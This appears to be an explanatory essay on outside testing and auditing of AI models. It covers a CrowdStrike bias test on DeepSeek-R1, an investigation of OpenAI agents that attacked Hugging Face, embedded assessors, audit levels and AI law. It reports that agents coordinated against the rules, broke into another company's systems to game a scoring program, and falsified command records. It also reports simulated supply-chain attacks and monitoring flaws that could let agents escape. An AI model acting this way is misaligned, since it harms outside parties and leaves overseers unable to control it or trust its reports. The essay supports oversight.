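An ordinary software bug usually appears every time someone repeats the same steps. A programmer can find the faulty line, change it and repeat the steps to confirm that the bug is gone.

Suppose DeepSeek received CrowdStrike's Tibet request as a bug report. An engineer who tried it once would get secure code about 73% of the time. A vulnerable answer would be weak evidence that the added phrase mattered, because about 19 of every 27 vulnerable answers would probably have been vulnerable without it. To have an 80% chance of confirming a rise in the share of vulnerable answers from 19% to 27.2%, the engineer would need about 410 answers to each version of the request. If the share without the phrase were actually 22.8%, the engineer would need about 1,500 answers to each.

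The engineer would also need the same version of the model. Anyone can keep a copy of R1's weights, but the operator of a hosted model may have changed it since the researcher's test.

A model has no faulty line of code to correct, so the developer tries to fix a flaw by training the model further, which may alter other behaviour, or by adding a filter, which may miss the same request in different words. The operator of a hosted model can make either change for every customer at once, but DeepSeek can't change the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded.

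CrowdStrike has published its list of phrases, so DeepSeek could train a new model to write secure code whenever one of them appears. That model would pass the same test, much as Crypto AG's repaired machines withstood the attacks that customers had reported. A tester would have to use sensitive subjects not on the list to find out whether the bias was gone.

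## OpenAI in 2026: outside investigators and embedded assessors

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, coordinating through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

Anyone could download and test DeepSeek-R1, but investigating this attack properly required OpenAI's help because one of the models involved was unreleased and the agents' records were on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI let three outside researchers study those records, and in November it announced that four organisations would assess its models from inside the company. In both cases OpenAI decided much of what the outsiders could see and publish.

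### Six days with the agents' records

An agent is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep each isolated from the others.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for safety risks, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first invited them for two days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and later invited them back twice.

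OpenAI gave the outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions, and its staff answered their questions. The investigation covered seven agreed questions, mostly about the week from 7 to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for preventing another attack.

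The investigators also could not query the main model. They could read its reasoning but could not run experiments, such as giving an agent a solvable exercise to see whether it would still join the attack.

They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents had received exercises that were impossible because of a mistake, so they looked for a way to trick the program that scored their work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, and stealing the answers seems to have been a lesser goal.

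The evidence for this motive comes from the agents' written reasoning, which an investigator at Hugging Face would not have had. The reasoning also shows that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it anyway, partly because they wanted to help the others.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. In about 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. The changes were small and meant to deceive the scoring program, not the investigators. But investigators can count only the false entries they recognise, so the true share may be higher. Records that the agents could not alter, such as logs kept on a separate machine, would be a useful check.

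Some findings also come from small samples. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine (30%) had received work that could be traced to a single coordinating agent. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

Three people could not read everything in six days. If each had spent ten hours a day on the messages, they would have had about nine seconds per message or file and no time for the transcripts. So they gave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

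Such mistakes matter little for a rough count of messages. They matter more when the investigators say they never saw something, because an AI reader gives the same answer whether it missed a detail or there was nothing to find.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms, but Wijk and colleagues could tell readers whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. They said it had not, apart from redactions they pointed out in the text. They also made changes to emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft. They took no payment.

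OpenAI wrote its own report, drawing partly on the outside investigators' work. The investigators did not see the report before publication, and their remit did not include checking its claims, so their investigation should not count as independent confirmation of OpenAI's account.

METR later called for broader investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants outsiders to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first investigation to establish the basic facts quickly. The work on the Hugging Face attack was closer to this narrower investigation.

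### More access, less publication

OpenAI had also worked with METR on different terms that year. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved in the attack. METR could query the model through an API, read its raw reasoning, and test a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

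From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had a researcher examine the software that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI gave the researchers access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but they were accompanied while on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities, including some that could have let agents escape monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the repairs.

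| Work | What the outsiders could examine | OpenAI's control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Model through an API, raw reasoning, questionnaire answers | Approval of the published post |
| Hugging Face investigation | Transcripts and staff interviews | Redaction of non-public information, which the investigators could disclose |
| Monitoring pilot | Internal code, documents and some staff | Only a broad summary published, with redactions the researchers could not independently disclose |

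The public learned the least about what outsiders saw in the monitoring pilot, even though it gave them some of the deepest access. OpenAI received a 61-page report. As with TETRA, keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed can protect people, but that does not explain why the researchers could not tell readers that OpenAI had removed something.

METR had more freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they operate outside the company's control, but could not have made them hard to stop. METR could therefore publish an unfavourable conclusion about companies that had agreed to take part.

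### Government testers

Governments have also obtained versions of models that customers cannot use. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute tested it with its cyber classifiers (filters that detect and block requests for help with hacking) switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other organisations rely on, without being asked and against targets outside its task. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

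With the filters off, the institute could test the model alone, as METR had done with its railfree copy of GPT-5.6 Sol. The 29.2% therefore measures how the model behaved in that simulation, not what an ordinary customer would encounter. It matters most where the filters are absent or someone has bypassed them.

The institute depends on companies' cooperation because no British law requires them to hand over a model before release. Although it has government authority, it has little more legal power than METR to demand such access.

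### The four embedded assessors

In all this work except the investigation and the monitoring pilot, outsiders depended on material that companies sent them. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such material is insufficient and often arrives too late. External testers usually received the final version of a model shortly before release. By then, a company's own staff might have been using it for months, and a dangerous model could already have done damage inside the company. Apollo says tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

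In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent assessors work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI named its first four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Saved versions of the model, training and test records, monitoring records |
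| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, relevant code and training data, test results, flagged behaviour |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Problems that appear during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's software |

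In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Alignment means the model does what its developer intends.

METR can set its own priorities and design its own tests, but only within the one training run. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. A clean result would provide little evidence about other runs. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed to a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

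Apollo's team will spend far more time at OpenAI than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 520 working days, compared with at most 18 for the three investigators in July and August. Apollo's team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

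Apollo can query versions of a model from different stages of training, so it may be able to tell when a behaviour first appeared. But its access covers only agreed models, periods and claims. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material looks bad. An outsider who has not seen a document may find it hard to tell why OpenAI withheld it.

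OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. They can publish what an employee told them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they can report the refusal. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. If Apollo didn't have those records, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement.

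Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge for themselves.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the fullest account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, will start in early December and stay for six weeks. They can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. That list could be one of the most useful parts of Transluce's report, because it would show readers what the assessors wanted to examine but could not.

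Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. The public version must leave out all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was internal. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model, under this agreement it could tell the committee but not the public.

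Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. It has the clearest white-box role of the four, although Mother Jones notes that its promised "deep access" is undefined. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but thezvi thinks the arrangement looks more like contract work than independent assessment. That seems fair, though the work could still make the models safer.

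None of the four has the stated task of searching for a planted backdoor. Apollo comes closest, because a model with a secret loyalty might try to undermine its developer's control. But a backdoor that needs a secret trigger would probably not activate during Apollo's tests. Apollo will see only the training data that OpenAI considers relevant to its questions, and it may have no reason to ask for the few documents that planted the trigger.

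### Short of "employee-like access"

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticized all four assessors' access as very narrow and said that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

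Internal messages can show what people thought before they knew an outsider would ask, as Juniper's emails might have done. Conversations can also reveal problems that assessors would not have thought to look for, but an employee who knows about such a problem is less likely to mention it if management chose the people in the room.

thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor could find that a model behaved well in tests without learning whether staff had skipped a required review.

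OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some limits. AI companies worry that an assessor might take secrets to a competitor, and Slack messages can contain personal information and trade secrets. These concerns justify supervised devices, confidentiality agreements and a ban on joining a rival soon afterwards, but they are a weaker reason for letting the company choose all the witnesses.

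The pilots fall short of Altman's promise, as critics say, but they give outsiders material that customers and most previous evaluators could not see. The follow-up planned with Transluce for early 2027 would go further. According to OpenAI's announcement, it would last about eight weeks and cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

### The October dismissals

The limits on conversations matter more because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers. thezvi reports that these researchers had worked closely with the outside investigators on the Hugging Face report. The stated reason for the October dismissals was that the researchers had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

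The three see the November programme as a retreat from Altman's promise, and say that its rules make it easy for OpenAI to conceal whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week he left. He said he asked colleagues why the auditors were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

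OpenAI's stated reason could be valid. A company that admits outsiders still needs rules about what its staff may tell them, and an employee can break those rules with good intentions. The public cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing exactly what the three employees shared and what they had permission to share. Fair or not, the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly, because an employee who is unsure what the rules allow can avoid the risk by telling an assessor as little as possible.

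### Who pays, and who gets invited back

Transluce and the Hugging Face investigators declined payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides its equipment. Declining payment removes one reason to be lenient, but an assessor who wants to study unreleased models still has another, because it needs the company to invite it back.

Other ties can be harder to judge. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but OpenAI might try to buy Goodfire again, so readers of Goodfire's findings should know about its earlier interest.

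Anthropic appointed the consulting firm Accenture as an outside assessor, which led to a dispute about the companies' commercial ties. They had announced a joint business group in December 2025, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Anthropic's Claude models. A large consulting firm can supply more staff than a small nonprofit and is used to handling clients' secrets. But Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude, so a damaging report about Anthropic could hurt Accenture's sales.

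Payment alone does not determine whether an assessor is independent. Huawei paid its British inspectors and they were still tough on it, but a government agency supervised them and Huawei's customers received their findings. An assessor with commercial ties needs a similar safeguard, such as a separate body that chooses the questions and receives the full report.

### Levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. A level describes how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is.

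In a level 1 audit, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company provides. Level 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives auditors deeper access and covers more of the organisation. At levels 3 and 4, auditors depend less and less on the company's honesty. Level 4 requires continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, and nobody can yet carry out such an audit in full.

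The six-week Transluce pilot looks closest to level 1. Apollo's longer stay and its access to training data and staff go somewhat further, but OpenAI still chooses many of the records and witnesses. Neither assessment could rule out deception by OpenAI. An assessor testing a saved version of a model, for example, needs a way to confirm that OpenAI actually uses that version, much as Huawei's inspectors had to match source code to the running product.

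The levels would help readers most when an audit finds nothing wrong, because that result means little if the assessors had little chance to find a fault.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the European Commission has a legal power that OpenAI's assessors lack. Under the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It can do this if the documents supplied are not enough to judge whether the company complies with the law, or to investigate a serious risk affecting the whole EU. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine companies that refuse, up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

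This power can be used when there is a reason to investigate, but the Act does not require a routine independent audit of every leading model. Developers of the most capable models must test them but can do much of the testing themselves.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. The law does not require an independent audit, so a developer can comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which could matter to someone unwilling to speak through a company's approved channels.

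The state can also go to court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over internal messages and make its employees testify, whether or not the company approves.

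New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it focuses on published safety plans and incident reports. It requires serious incidents to be reported within 72 hours, but does not give outside assessors a right to enter a company.

OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. A signatory that refused its auditor a document or ended the audit early would be breaking its promise, but the accord has no legal force, so nobody could use it to make the company comply.
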